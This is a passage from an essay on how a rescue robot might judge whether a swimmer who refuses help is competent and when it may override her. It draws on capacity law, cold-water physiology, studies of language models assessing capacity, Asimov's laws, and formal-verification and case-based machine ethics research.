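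The English test for decision-making capacity, in section 3 of the Mental Capacity Act, is whether a person can understand, retain and weigh the relevant information and communicate a choice. Someone who lacks any one of these four abilities is unable to make the decision. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of each option and of making no decision. The test is *functional* because it assesses what a person can do with the information, not her diagnosis.

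The swimmer needs to retain the information only briefly, and the assessor must explain it in a way that suits her circumstances, using simple words or pictures if necessary. A person can communicate by blinking or squeezing a hand, according to Age UK's *One minute guide to the Mental Capacity Act 2005*, so a raised arm should be enough.

American doctors use a slightly different list, which *Evaluating Medical Decision-Making Capacity in Practice* gives as understanding, appreciation, reasoning and communicating a choice. Appreciation means recognising that the information applies to oneself. The swimmer who expects the wind to drop could fail on this point, because she can repeat the forecast but doesn't believe it. *Ethical considerations for the use of artificial intelligence in medical decision-making capacity* (MacIntyre, Cockerill and colleagues, 2023) warns clinicians not to mistake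 disagreement for incapacity. The robot should therefore ask "What did I tell you about the wind?" rather than "What will the wind do?", which she could fail just by disagreeing.

| Ability | What a clinician looks for | What a robot could ask in the waves |
|---|---|---|
| Understand | The patient explains her condition and options in her own words | What could happen if you get too tired and nobody is near? |
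| Retain | She still has the information when she decides | A minute later: what did I tell you about the wind? |
| Weigh | She compares the risks and benefits and explains her choice | Why do you want to stay in? |
| Communicate | She expresses a stable choice by any means | Shall I leave you in the water? Raise an arm for yes |

The ability to weigh information is the hardest to check. "I'm fine" could be a considered conclusion or a reflex. A raised arm can communicate a choice but shows almost nothing about the reasoning behind it, so a robot that can see a swimmer but not hear her may be able to tell that she is refusing but not whether she is competent. She may also decline to answer questions. MacIntyre and colleagues say that clinicians shouldn't automatically treat this as incapacity, and someone who has just told a robot to leave her alone has an obvious reason not to answer its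 questions.

The MacCAT-T, the structured interview that researchers use most often to assess competence, needs a trained examiner and takes 15 to 20 minutes, according to *Measures of healthcare decision-making ability in cognitive aging*. The examiner rates each answer from 0 to 2, but the manual sets no overall pass mark, as *Reliability of clinical judgment for evaluation of informed consent* points out. The examiner therefore has to judge what the scores mean, and a robot's designers would have to program that judgement in advance.

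Clinicians also look for reversible causes of incapacity. WikEM's *Capacity Assessment* lists low oxygen, infection and intoxication among them. A doctor can warm a confused patient, or wait for a drunk one to sober up, and then ask again. At sea, the only way to warm the swimmer is to take her out of the water, which she has refused.

### What cold water does to her answers

Sudden immersion in water below about 25 °C sets off *cold shock*, an involuntary gasp followed by fast breathing that the person can't control. *Mechanisms of drowning in children* reports that it is worst at 10 to 15 °C, peaks after about 30 seconds and lasts two or three minutes, and that adults' breathing rate rises by 450% in the first minute. *Recent updates on cold adaptation in population and laboratory studies* gives a rise of more than 110%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Someone breathing like that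 may be unable to finish a sentence even if her mind is clear. If she has just fallen off a boat, the robot should wait about three minutes before treating a failed answer as evidence that she isn't competent. A swimmer who has covered 400 metres from the beach doesn't need this allowance, because her cold shock ended long ago.

Her nerves and muscles cool next, and then her core. Hypothermia develops after about 30 minutes in adults, according to *Cold shock response in healthy children*, so she may lose much of her ability to swim while she can still think clearly. A lucid answer doesn't show that she can get back to the beach, and her sense of her stamina may be ten minutes out of date. The robot can check how well she is swimming without asking her, by tracking her speed and how high she holds her head.

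As the core cools further, speech becomes slurred, and confusion and drowsiness follow. The swimmer may not notice any of this. Alcohol also slurs speech and impairs judgement. *Hypothesized mechanisms of death in swimming* includes drunkenness among the causes, but it bases this on only two cases, which are little evidence of how often a rescuer will meet a drunk person who refuses help. Since cold, drink and a speech impediment can sound alike, the robot should give much more weight to what she says than to how she sounds.

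Panic can also stop someone from weighing their options. A panicking swimmer is probably more likely to grab the robot than to send it away, unless the robot is what frightens her. In that case, backing off a few metres might improve her capacity more than another explanation would. *Moving in extreme environments*, a review of open-water swimming, describes a theory that cold water can trigger dangerous heart rhythms in people with certain medical conditions, and that anger adds to the risk. If that is right, a robot that keeps arguing with a cold swimmer could slightly increase the danger she is in.

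### Someone who can still argue

People in the last stage of drowning rarely look as though they are drowning. DAN's *What Drowning Really Looks Like* quotes Francesco Pia, who named this stage the instinctive drowning response. The person's mouth keeps sinking below the surface, and it isn't above water long enough for her to breathe out, breathe in and call for help. She can't wave either, because she is instinctively pressing her arms down on the water to lift her mouth clear. She typically goes under within 20 to 60 seconds. According to the University of Maryland School of Medicine, about 750 children drown in a year, half of them within 25 yards of an adult, who in some cases watches without realising that the child is drowning.

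A swimmer who can shout "leave me alone" is therefore almost certainly not in this stage. She may still be in what *The Instinctive Drowning Response*, published by ITS Tactical, calls aquatic distress, in which people are in trouble but have the breath and presence of mind to shout. Her arguing shows that she can breathe, but it is weak evidence of competence, since confused people argue too, and no evidence that she will be safe in five minutes.

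The robot should treat silence as a stronger sign of danger than argument. If the swimmer has been arguing and stops answering, she may be drowning, and a robot that waits for her to withdraw her refusal may wait until she is dead. A program trained to recognise gestures might also mistake the way she presses down on the water on both sides for waving the robot away. She can't take hold of a float in this state, so the robot has to be able to grip her.

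### How well machines judge capacity on land

The most direct test so far is by Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*. They gave three language models, ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, written summaries of the cases of 234 adults whom Turkish courts had referred for assessment. Each model chose between full guardianship for mental disorder, three other legal measures and no guardianship. The models matched the decisions of a board of three medical specialists in 79.5% to 86.3% of cases, but a program that always recommended full guardianship would have matched the board in 65.8%.

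The models did well on the clear cases, recognising 91% to 97% of the people who needed no guardianship. But for 27 people, the board recommended a measure meant for those who ask for help because of age, disability or illness. The models got only 22% to 30% of these right and mostly chose full guardianship instead. This was partly because the summaries left out whether the person had asked for help. But Aydogan and colleagues think the models also gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities people still had. A rescue robot with the same tendency would be too quick to seize a swimmer who was cold but lucid. Asking it again wouldn't help much, since each model repeated at least 94% of its answers a month later.

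*Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (Mugu, Carr and colleagues, 2025) tested three older models on 44 invented yes-or-no cases, including refusals of treatment. In one, a fully oriented 79-year-old man with chest pain refuses to go with the ambulance crew his wife has called. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of five doctors in 27 cases, LLaMA 3.1 in 26 and Gemini 1.5 in 22, the number expected from tossing a coin. After the researchers reworked the instructions, the scores rose to between 38 and 40. They seem to have used the same cases to adjust the instructions and to measure the improvement, so the models would probably do less well on new cases.

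Newer models may well do better, but a greater worry for a robot's designers is that the original models tended to make the same mistakes, so a second model might confirm the first one's error. The models scored 0.73 for agreement with one another and at most 0.32 for agreement with the doctors on Cohen's and Fleiss's kappa, which measure agreement beyond chance from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, ten models rated symptoms from transcripts of simulated psychiatric interviews. The best were 72% accurate and did better than 64% of the early-career clinicians who had watched the full recordings. The clinicians tended to find symptoms that weren't there, while the models more often marked a symptom as "not assessable", especially when it depended on observation. This caution would be useful in a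 rescue robot, provided that its program didn't treat "not assessable" as "incompetent".

Machines can also assess some kinds of distress from a face. MacIntyre and colleagues cite an algorithm that gave surgical patients exactly the right pain score in 53% of cases, compared with 14.9% for nurses. But a person in pain may still be competent to refuse rescue, and a hospital patient's face is much easier to see than the face of someone in the water whom waves keep covering.

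These settings differ greatly from open water, because most of the models worked from text that people had tidied up. Even for retention, the simplest ability to test, *Automated Scoring of Narrative Recall Assessments Using Large Language Models* (Kleiman, Rader and colleagues, 2025) used transcripts that a person had already corrected. GPT-4o scored how well 28 people remembered a story, and its scores correlated at about 0.65 with those of human raters. In *Assessing the Limitations of Large Language Models*, the best agreement (kappa) between a model and the hospital's own team was 0.22 when the models were given heart patients' original medical reports, and 0.63 when they were given case summaries and added guidelines.

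Researchers often leave out the kind of recording a rescue robot would have to work with. *Evaluating the Pediatric Behavior Guidance of Students Based on Actual Clinical Transcripts* excluded ten of its 50 initial videos, eight because they weren't mainly in English and two because the sound was poor. Good results with simulated people are also a poor guide to results with real people, which they only weakly predicted in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, the diagnoses of all six models became markedly less accurate when the simulated patient reasoned in a biased way. A swimmer who insists that the wind is about to drop might mislead a robot in the same way.

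None of these experiments involved anyone in the water, so the 79.5% to 86.3% from the Turkish cases is not an estimate of a rescue robot's accuracy. A better language model would narrow the gap, but it couldn't recover words the robot can't hear because of the wind.

### Two questions and a thousand swimmers

Even a rough test can be useful if the robot interprets the result correctly. Suppose that 70% of people who refuse rescue in a storm are competent. The robot asks each of them two short questions, one about what could happen and one, a minute later, about what it told her. A competent person passes 90% of the time and an incompetent one 30%. These numbers are invented. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that someone is competent (C) after a pass or a fail is

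$$P(C\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.7\times0.9}{0.7\times0.9+0.3\times0.3}=\frac{0.63}{0.72}=87.5\%$$

$$P(C\mid\text{fail})=\frac{0.7\times0.1}{0.7\times0.1+0.3\times0.7}=\frac{0.07}{0.28}=25\%$$

Among 1,000 such swimmers, 630 competent and 90 incompetent people pass, while 70 competent and 210 incompetent people fail. A swimmer who fails therefore has a 25% probability of being competent. This is below the 50% threshold in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, so a fail would be enough to suggest incapacity if the robot had no other evidence. It would usually have more, and a court might reasonably object to counting other people's refusals as evidence against this swimmer.

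Suppose that wind drowns out a third of the answers and the robot scores every answer it can't hear as a fail. Competent swimmers then pass 60% of the time and incompetent ones 20%. A language barrier could weaken the test more, because it mostly affects people who would otherwise have passed. Suppose it cuts the pass rates to 40% and 20%.

| Conditions | Competent people who pass | Incompetent people who pass | Probability of competence after a pass | After a fail |
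|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear conversation | 90% | 30% | 87.5% | 25% |
| Wind hides a third of the answers | 60% | 20% | 87.5% | 54% |
| Language barrier | 40% | 20% | 82% | 64% |

With wind or a language barrier, a pass is still almost as strong evidence of competence as before, but a fail is much weaker evidence of incompetence. In the wind, someone who fails is still more likely than not to be competent, and with a language barrier, a fail barely lowers the estimated chance of competence from the original 70%. The robot should record an answer it couldn't hear as no answer, and try another language or a picture before deciding that the person has failed.

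If the errors were independent, failing the test a second time in a clear conversation would lower the probability of competence from 25% to about 5%. The actual drop is smaller because a strong accent or hearing loss can make a competent person fail both times.

Even in calm water, the two questions would reveal little about the swimmer who wants to die. She may understand what will happen and remember every word, but the questions are unlikely to show whether severe depression prevents her from weighing what she knows.

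The pass rates would also be hard to measure. MacIntyre and colleagues note that capacity assessment has no gold standard to check results against. Researchers could question volunteers in a cold tank, but could hardly cool them until they were dangerously confused.

### Dragging out the competent and abandoning the confused

If the robot used force on everyone who failed the competence test in a clear conversation, it would drag 70 competent people in every 1,000 out of the water. Each would lose her swim and her say over her own body, and some would be hurt. If it also left everyone who passed, it would leave 90 incompetent people in the water. At the original case's 30% risk of death, about 27 of them would die, compared with about two if it had used force. Their real risk is probably higher, because a confused person may stop swimming or head out to sea.

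Failing to rescue a confused person is therefore the worse mistake in most cases, but it is much less deadly if the robot stands by. If the robot stays with the 90 people instead of leaving, about seven die. Staying also lets the robot notice that it was wrong. It has to stay very close, because drowning generally leads to cardiac arrest within two minutes, according to *Cold Water Swimming*. Among the open-water drowning victims described there who recovered well, 88% had been underwater for less than six minutes.

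Dragging out a competent person isn't reversible either, since letting her go doesn't undo having seized her. Bad conditions make this mistake much more common. In the wind example, a robot that treated every unheard answer as a fail would drag out 280 competent people instead of 70, and the number of incompetent people whose refusals it accepted would fall only from 90 to 60.

A rescue service could check its competence test by asking people it rescued by force, once they are warm, what they remember and whether they meant what they said. Gratitude would not prove that someone had been incompetent, since a person can be glad of a rescue she had every right to refuse. But if many of them gave clear and consistent reasons for refusing, the test would be judging too many competent people incompetent.

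### Why a refusal can expire

Clinicians assess capacity for a particular decision at a particular time, and the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* defines it the same way. If the swimmer passes an assessment at three o'clock, that shows she could decide then. If she is slurring her words and giving muddled answers at half past, the robot can't use the earlier result as evidence that she is still competent.

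A swimmer's refusal can still stand after she loses the ability to repeat it. It stops applying when her situation changes to one it didn't cover. If she was strong and clear-headed when she said only "leave me alone", her refusal doesn't cover becoming confused or starting to drown.

A swimmer's refusal can stop being valid even if her mind stays clear. If the forecast worsens, or she becomes too weak to swim back to the beach, the foreseeable consequences of staying in the water change, so the robot should tell her and ask again. If she refuses again, the new refusal covers the new danger. If she says yes at any point, the robot should help her at once and skip the questions.

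Asking her a question every minute would tire her and come close to harassment, but with half an hour between questions the robot could miss her whole decline from clear speech to silence. It could watch her breathing, stroke and head position all the time, and speak only when one of them changes or several minutes have passed. If she competently tells it to stop asking, it can still keep watching.

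While a person who refuses rescue can still explain how far her refusal extends, the robot should ask whether it may pull her out if she stops answering. If she says no and clearly understands the question, her falling silent doesn't end the refusal, because that is the situation the robot asked her about.

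## Can a fixed ranking of duties settle the conflict?

A robot's designers could decide in advance which duty comes first and keep that order in every case. An order of this kind is a *lexical ranking*. It works like a dictionary, where the second letter matters only between words that share the first, so a lower duty counts only when the higher ones leave a tie. Let A₀ be the set of options open to the robot, and let vₖ(a) measure how badly option a breaches the k-th duty. The robot narrows its options one duty at a time,

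$$A_k=\{a\in A_{k-1} : v_k(a)\le v_k(b)\ \text{for every } b\in A_{k-1}\},$$

and then does something from the last set. For the swimmer, nearly everything depends on which duty the designers put first.

### Preventing harm first

Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics are the best-known ranking. The First Law forbids a robot from injuring a human being or, through inaction, allowing one to come to harm. The Second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with the other two.

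"Leave me alone" is at most an order under the Second Law, and the First Law overrides it. Pulling a swimmer out by force carries the lowest risk of death, so the robot does this to all six. This is the right result for the swimmer confused by cold and probably for the unconscious one, but the robot reaches it without considering anyone's state of mind.

The robot would have to override a refusal even on a calm day. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a competent swimmer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in the next hour if she stays in the water and a 1 in a million chance on the beach. If the robot can bring her in without hurting her, it must, because her risk is lower there. Estimated risks are almost never exactly equal, so the Second Law would almost never affect what the robot does to someone in the water. The designers could tell it to ignore tiny risks, but that would be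 using a threshold, which has its own problems.

The First Law also does not rank its own two duties. In Robohub's *Asimov's laws of robotics are not the moral guidelines they appear to be* (2017), Sorell gives the example of a drone that kills attackers to save other people, and so both follows the law and breaks it. A robot that may have to dislocate a swimmer's shoulder to save her is in a similar position.

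Asimov's robots don't follow a strict ranking either. In his story "Runaround", which Sorell retells, a robot called Speedy is sent to fetch selenium and meets a toxic gas that could destroy it. It retreats, turns back to carry out its order, and keeps circling until its owners put themselves in danger, which triggers the First Law. If obedience strictly outranked self-protection, Speedy would have walked into the gas.

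### Winfield's robots and the hole

The roboticist Alan Winfield and his colleagues tested a ranking of this kind on real robots. *Experiments designing an ethical robot* (Robohub, 2014) starts with a robot and a human heading towards a hole. The robot can stand still, turn left, go straight on or turn right. Turning right will probably make it bump into the human, but may be the only way to keep her out of the hole.

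The robot carries a simulation of itself and its surroundings, which Winfield calls a consequence engine. Before acting, it simulates each available action to predict what will happen to itself and to the human. If the human would be equally safe whatever the robot did, it picks an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise, it picks the action that leaves the human in the least danger.

A second robot stood in for the human and drove straight at the hole, a marked area on the floor. The rescuer headed it off every time. Winfield's team then added another stand-in, so that two were in danger at about the same moment. Over 33 runs, the rescuer saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. In the 14 failures it had time to save one, but it started towards one stand-in, detected the other and changed course. Winfield had deliberately not programmed a rule for choosing between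 them, partly because he thought ethicists, not engineers, should decide that.

*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes this system and a later one, which used Nao robots and simulated only a sample of the possible actions. The programs scored each option on measures such as how close it would bring a human or the robot to danger and how far the robot would be from its goal. None of these measures can represent a refusal. The robot would treat a person who wanted to walk up to the hole and look inside the same way as one who hadn't seen it.

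The robots standing in for people couldn't refuse rescue. They were programmed to avoid collisions, so they turned aside when the rescuer came near. A swimmer can go around a robot or push it away, and the rule would then require the robot to keep trying. Winfield claimed only that his robot was "minimally ethical" and that such robots could be useful, which seems fair for a robot whose task was to keep others out of a hole.

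### Putting autonomy first

Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, rank the duties the other way round. They had in mind a home robot for frail older people who live alone and still have decision-making capacity. They list six values that its design should promote:

- autonomy, or being able to set goals in life and choose the means;
- independence, or being able to carry out those goals without other people's permission, help or resources;
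- enablement, or having access to the means of realising them;
- safety, or being able readily to avoid pain or harm;
- privacy, or being able to pursue goals unobserved;
- social connectedness, or regular contact with friends and loved ones and safe access to chosen strangers.

When these values conflict, autonomy should normally prevail. Sorell and Draper argue that we let younger adults make their own mistakes, and that old people are no less adult. Someone who would rather be bruised for a week than use a walking frame should therefore be able to switch off the robot's reminders to use it.

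A strict version of this order, with respect for competent refusals first and preventing harm second, gives sensible answers in both swimmer cases, provided the robot judges competence correctly. For the informed swimmer, the first duty rules out force but permits both leaving and standing by. The second duty then requires standing by, because the risk of harm is 8% rather than 30%. The swimmer confused by cold has not made a competent refusal, so the first duty rules out nothing and the second requires force.

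Sorell and Draper don't defend the strict version, however. In the University of Warwick's press release, *Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics supplemented for 21st century care robots* (2014), Sorell says autonomy might not come first when older people lack legal capacity, when they are highly dependent, or when living in their own way is "highly likely to lead to the need for rescue".

The last exception covers the informed swimmer, since most people would say that someone 400 metres out in a rising storm is highly likely to need rescue. This holds even if a 30% risk of death isn't "highly likely", because far more people need rescuing than would die without it. Some exhausted swimmers are washed ashore by luck.

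In a home, the exception removes little of the protection the ranking gives to refusals. The ranking still protects a person's choice to walk without a frame, and an 89-year-old's choice not to join an online fishing forum. But a rescue robot mostly meets people who are likely to need rescue, so the exception removes nearly all of that protection. The ranking would protect a swimmer's refusal mainly when she was not in danger from the sea.

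It is less clear what replaces the ranking when the exception applies. Safety might move to the top, which would restore Asimov's order in every emergency. Or autonomy might only lose its automatic priority, in which case the ranking gives no answer. Sorell and Draper seem closer to the second reading. They write that autonomy "can be outweighed" when respecting it would threaten a user's life or physical well-being, but they deny that safety is the supreme value, because many threats to safety produce only minor or survivable harm. So when a life is at stake, they would have to weigh the values instead of ranking them.

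The press release doesn't give a reason for the exception, and the reason also matters. If the exception is meant to spare rescuers trouble and danger, the case for it is much weaker when the rescuer is an uncrewed robot. If it is based on the fact that death ends a person's autonomy, it repeats Mill's slavery argument, which was weak when applied to a swimmer who will probably survive.

Sorell and Draper also discuss a person who tells a lifting robot to drop him off a high balcony. They would program the robot not to comply even if the person were competent to make the request, because the robot normally couldn't tell whether he was. That seems right, but this robot, like the care robot asked for more wine, only has to withhold a service, so the example doesn't support seizing a swimmer who refuses rescue.

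After testing their ranking on focus groups, Draper and Sorell conceded that safety might matter more than they had supposed. In *A tentative proposal for an ethical framework* (2014), they had already concluded that participants respected older people's choices only above certain thresholds of mental capacity and independence. A rescue robot's designers could add a threshold of danger.

### A threshold at 10%

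Suppose the robot must respect a competent refusal unless the risk of death exceeds 10%, when preventing death ranks first instead. The robot no longer drags people out of calm seas, and it no longer has to respect a refusal from someone who will certainly die in five minutes without rescue.

The designers first have to say whether the rule refers to the risk if the robot leaves or the risk if it stands by. For the informed swimmer, these are 30% and 8%, so the rule requires force on the first reading and forbids it on the second. The second reading is more sensible, because a robot that respects her refusal will stand by, so she may stay in the water for now.

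Then the storm gets slightly worse, and her risk with the robot beside her rises from 9.9% to 10.1%. If 1,000 swimmers each face a 9.9% risk, the robots seize nobody and about 99 die. At 10.1%, the robots seize all 1,000, and if force still carries a 2% risk, about 20 die instead of about 101. It is hard to believe that using force on 1,000 people is justified when 101 would otherwise die but not when 99 would.

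A defender of the threshold can reply that every program has to switch between holding back and using force at some point, because a robot either seizes a swimmer or doesn't. Speed limits and voting ages also have sharp cutoffs, and few people want to abolish them. This is a good reply when the reasons for and against force are about equal at the threshold, because either action is then defensible and the abrupt switch does little harm.

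But no single threshold can mark the point where the reasons for and against force are equal for every swimmer. A swimmer who has clearly explained her refusal three times has a stronger claim to be left alone than one who is only just competent to refuse. Force is also more dangerous in some rescues than in others. If the waves were so bad that pulling her out carried a 9% risk of death, the rule would still require it when leaving her carried a 10.1% risk, although the rescue would lower her risk by only about one percentage point. The designers could adjust the threshold for each of these factors, but they would then be weighing the duties instead of following a fixed ranking.

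The robot also has only an estimate of the risk. Suppose its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. If a swimmer's true risk is 8%, there is about a 25% chance that the robot will estimate it above 10% and seize her by mistake. If her true risk is 12%, there is the same chance that the estimate will fall below 10%. With a standard deviation of 1 point, each mistake would happen about 2% of the time. Nobody has shown that a robot could estimate one person's chance of drowning that precisely, and a less precise robot could not distinguish 9.9% from 10.1%.

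The estimate will also change from minute to minute. If it moves from 9% to 11% and back as waves hide the swimmer's face, a robot that follows each reading will close in, back off and close in again, much as Winfield's robot switched back and forth between two stand-ins for people. Engineers can prevent this by setting two thresholds, so that the robot starts using force above 12%, for example, and stops only below 8%. Whether it uses force on a swimmer at 10% would then depend on her risk a few minutes earlier, which is a strange basis for her rights.

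### Policies that list what a plan violates

Computer scientists have put rankings into a more exact form. Louise Dennis and Michael Fisher, who work on proving things about the behaviour of robots, define an *ethical policy* in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) as a pair

$$Pol=\langle \mathbb{E},\ \geq\rangle,$$

where 𝔼 is a finite set of ethical principles and ≥ is a total order on them. "Total" means that for any two principles, the policy settles which is worse to violate or makes them equally bad.

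Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, built a fixed ranking of principles into a program for uncrewed aircraft. When the aircraft's normal plans fail, a separate planner supplies new ones, each with a list of the principles it might violate. The program prefers the plan whose gravest violation is least serious and, if plans tie, the one with fewer such violations. In one example, an aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. Turning left risks damaging the aircraft and the runway lights. Turning right risks damaging the aircraft and hitting a person. Going straight on risks only a collision with a crewed aircraft, but that is the gravest violation. The program turns left, even though that might violate two principles.

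At sea, the policy might contain the principles "do not let her die" and "do not override her refusal". The difficulty is that Dennis and colleagues consider only whether a plan violates a principle, not to what degree. If any risk of death counts as a violation, then 30%, 8% and 2% look the same. The designers have to say how much risk counts, and the answer changes the result:

| Risk of death that counts as a violation | Options that violate "do not let her die" | Choice if preventing death ranks first | Choice if her refusal ranks first |
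|---|---|---|---|
| Any risk | Leave, stand by, force | Leave or stand by | Leave or stand by |
| Above 5% | Leave, stand by | Force | Leave or stand by |
| Above 10% | Leave | Stand by | Stand by |

In the first row, the robot never uses force, even when preventing death ranks first, because force adds a second violation and the planner doesn't count the lower risk in its favor. In the third row, the order of the principles makes no difference. The engineer who decides what the planner counts as a violation settles the case, whether people put safety or autonomy first.

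### What a proof about a ranking proves

A great advantage of fixed rankings is that engineers can check them. In *model checking*, a computer explores every possible run of a program, or of a model of it, and tests whether a given statement holds in all of them. Winfield's 33 runs, by contrast, could show only what happened in those runs.

In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) rebuilt the consequence engine so that they could check it. Their program scores each outcome by severity, with 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. It keeps the actions with the lowest total for humans, then narrows these to the ones with the lowest total for the robot. They gave the program four actions with every possible combination of outcomes. They proved that whenever it selects an action predicted to put a human in the hole, all the other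 actions would put a human there too.

The proof covers the program's choices but doesn't guarantee a rescue. When Dennis and colleagues ran the program in a simulated five-by-five grid with two humans, they couldn't prove that nobody would fall into the hole. One human never did, but the other fell in about 72% of the time. The robot always moved first to the far corner, the closest point to its goal that it could safely reach, which left the hole between it and that human. The researchers acknowledge that the program can't foresee that an action will leave it with only bad options later. A robot standing by could make a similar mistake if it drifted downwind of the swimmer while she was still strong and then couldn't get back to her in time.

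They also acknowledge that the program gives an outcome the same badness score whatever the circumstances. A collision scores 4 whether the human wanted the robot to grab her or had just told it not to, so the proof would still hold for a robot that ignored every refusal.

A robot can be proven to follow its ranking of duties and still act on false beliefs or on a ranking that doesn't match people's values. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) shows that a program chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs", meaning the statements it stores about the world. If a rescue robot stored "confused" for a lucid swimmer with a speech impediment, it could follow its ranking without error and still seize her wrongly. In later work using Asimov's laws as a test code of ethics, Dennis and Fisher report proving that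 a robot violated the Third Law only when every other plan violated the First or Second. They add that this didn't establish whether the ranking matched the values of the people it affects.

Asking those people to approve the ranking isn't enough either. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that was supposed to switch on the lights and evacuate people if a fire broke out at night. Its program used the principle of double effect rather than a ranking of duties. That principle forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. The designers gave people's safety a value of 10 and, because electricity costs money, gave having the lights on a value of −1. The lights therefore counted as a bad effect. They were also a means to safety, because people needed them to see their way out, so the program ruled out switching them on and the evacuation failed. Most homeowners would have approved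 both values because they look harmless.

Dennis and Fisher therefore also check particular scenarios. They confirmed, for example, that an aircraft would use a public road for an emergency landing only if no empty field was available. A rescue robot's designers could do the same with the six swimmers. To decide which answers are right, the designers might borrow the Andersons' "ethical Turing test". *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation of Risk-Based Ethical Decision Making Models* (2025) explains that this test compares a machine's choice in a dilemma with an ethicist's. If the ethicists disagreed about the informed swimmer, as they probably would, the designers would at least know that their ranking favored one side of a disputed question.

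Even so, the checks are worth having. If the designers ranked competent refusals first, they could prove before the robot entered the water that it would not use force on anyone it had classified as competent, under any combination of risk, weather and radio contact in their model. After a death, an investigator could compare the robot's records with the ranking to find out whether the program had failed or the designers had chosen a bad ranking. Neither check is possible with a lifeguard's judgement. But a robot that put preventing harm first could pass the same kind of check and would reliably drag competent swimmers out of a calm sea.

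## Can the duties be weighed case by case?

Designers who don't want a fixed ranking can weigh the duties in each case instead. The philosopher W. D. Ross gave the classic account of *prima facie* duties, which have no fixed order, in *The Right and the Good* (1930). Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, summarise his list:

- fidelity, or keeping promises and agreements;
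- reparation, or making amends for wrongs one has done;
- gratitude, or returning favours;
- justice, or treating people as they deserve, given their past behaviour and their rights;
- beneficence, or bringing about the most good;
- non-maleficence, or causing the least harm;
- self-improvement, or developing one's own talents.

Beneficence favours pulling the swimmer out, and non-maleficence counts against breaking her wrist while doing so. Respect for autonomy isn't on Ross's list of duties, though he allowed for changes to the list. Her refusal could still count under justice, which covers her rights, or under fidelity if a sign at the beach promised that the robots would respect refusals.

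When duties conflict, Ross tells people to use their intuition. Anderson and colleagues object that people could then justify doing whatever they liked by claiming that the duty favouring it mattered most. Robot designers have a more basic problem with Ross's advice, because they need a procedure that a program can follow.

### How the Andersons coded a refusal

Anderson and colleagues built such a procedure for one narrow question: whether a health worker should try again to persuade a competent adult patient who has refused a recommended treatment, or accept the patient's decision. They took the duties of non-maleficence, beneficence and respect for autonomy from Beauchamp and Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, a standard textbook. An ethicist scores each option on each duty, from −2 if it seriously violates the duty to +2 if it satisfies the duty as fully as possible.

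On autonomy, trying again scores −1. Accepting the refusal scores +2 if the worker believes the decision is fully autonomous, and +1 if she doesn't. A fully autonomous decision requires sufficient understanding and sufficient freedom from outside pressure and internal constraints such as pain or irrational fear. Anderson and Anderson (2015) explain in *Towards a Principle-Based Healthcare Agent* that they excluded a score of −2, which would have meant forcing the treatment on the patient, because they would not do that.

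In one of their cases, a man refuses an antibiotic because his long-standing religious beliefs forbid medication. The antibiotic would almost certainly cure his infection, and without it he will probably die.

| Option | Non-maleficence | Beneficence | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | +2 | +2 | −1 |
| Accept his refusal | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Accepting minus trying again | −4 | −4 | +3 |

Anderson and colleagues hold that the worker should accept his refusal, because it is fully autonomous and concerns his own body.

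They coded three more cases in the same way. A patient with a virus refuses a drug that could only ease his symptoms, because he has heard false rumours about its safety. The worker should accept his refusal, since too little is at stake. A patient with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, because he has convinced himself he is free of cancer. Another patient refuses simple surgery on a large facial growth, and his doctor believes depression explains the refusal. In the last two cases, the worker should try again.

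### A principle from four cases

The researchers gave the four cases to a program called MedEthEx, along with the same cases with the right and wrong options swapped, as examples of mistakes. The program used *inductive logic programming*, a kind of machine learning that searches for logical rules that fit all the correct examples and none of the mistakes. Let *n*, *b* and *a* be one option's advantage over the other in non-maleficence, beneficence and autonomy. The program learned to choose an option if at least one of these conditions holds:

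- *a* ≥ 3;
- *n* ≥ −1, *b* ≥ −3 and *a* ≥ −1;
- *n* ≥ 1 and *a* ≥ −2;
- *b* ≥ 3 and *a* ≥ −2.

Under this principle, the worker should challenge a refusal only if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either allow some harm or forgo a large benefit. Anderson and colleagues report that the principle also gave the right answer in the other 14 of the 18 cases possible under their coding.

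Oddly, this isn't quite weighing. Under the condition *a* ≥ 3, a fully autonomous refusal wins however much harm follows. Anderson and colleagues mention that simple weights could not express the relationships between the duties, and their own four cases are enough to prove it. Give the duties weights *w*ₙ, *w*_b and *w*ₐ, and choose the option with the higher weighted total. The antibiotic and cancer cases then require

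$$3w_a>4(w_n+w_b)\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2(w_n+w_b)>2w_a.$$

So *w*ₙ + *w*_b must be both less than three-quarters of *w*ₐ and more than *w*ₐ. That is impossible if *w*ₐ is positive, as the other two cases require.

This problem comes as much from the scoring scale as from the ethics. If accepting a fully autonomous refusal scored +10 instead of +2, ordinary weights could give all four right answers. Another remedy is to make the scores nonlinear. *METHAD*, a later system for medical ethics advice, gives numerical weights to factors such as whether a patient has decision-making capacity, adds them up, and passes the total through an S-shaped curve. A small difference in the total can then matter more in the middle of the range than at either end.

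### When the robot reminds, gives way or reports

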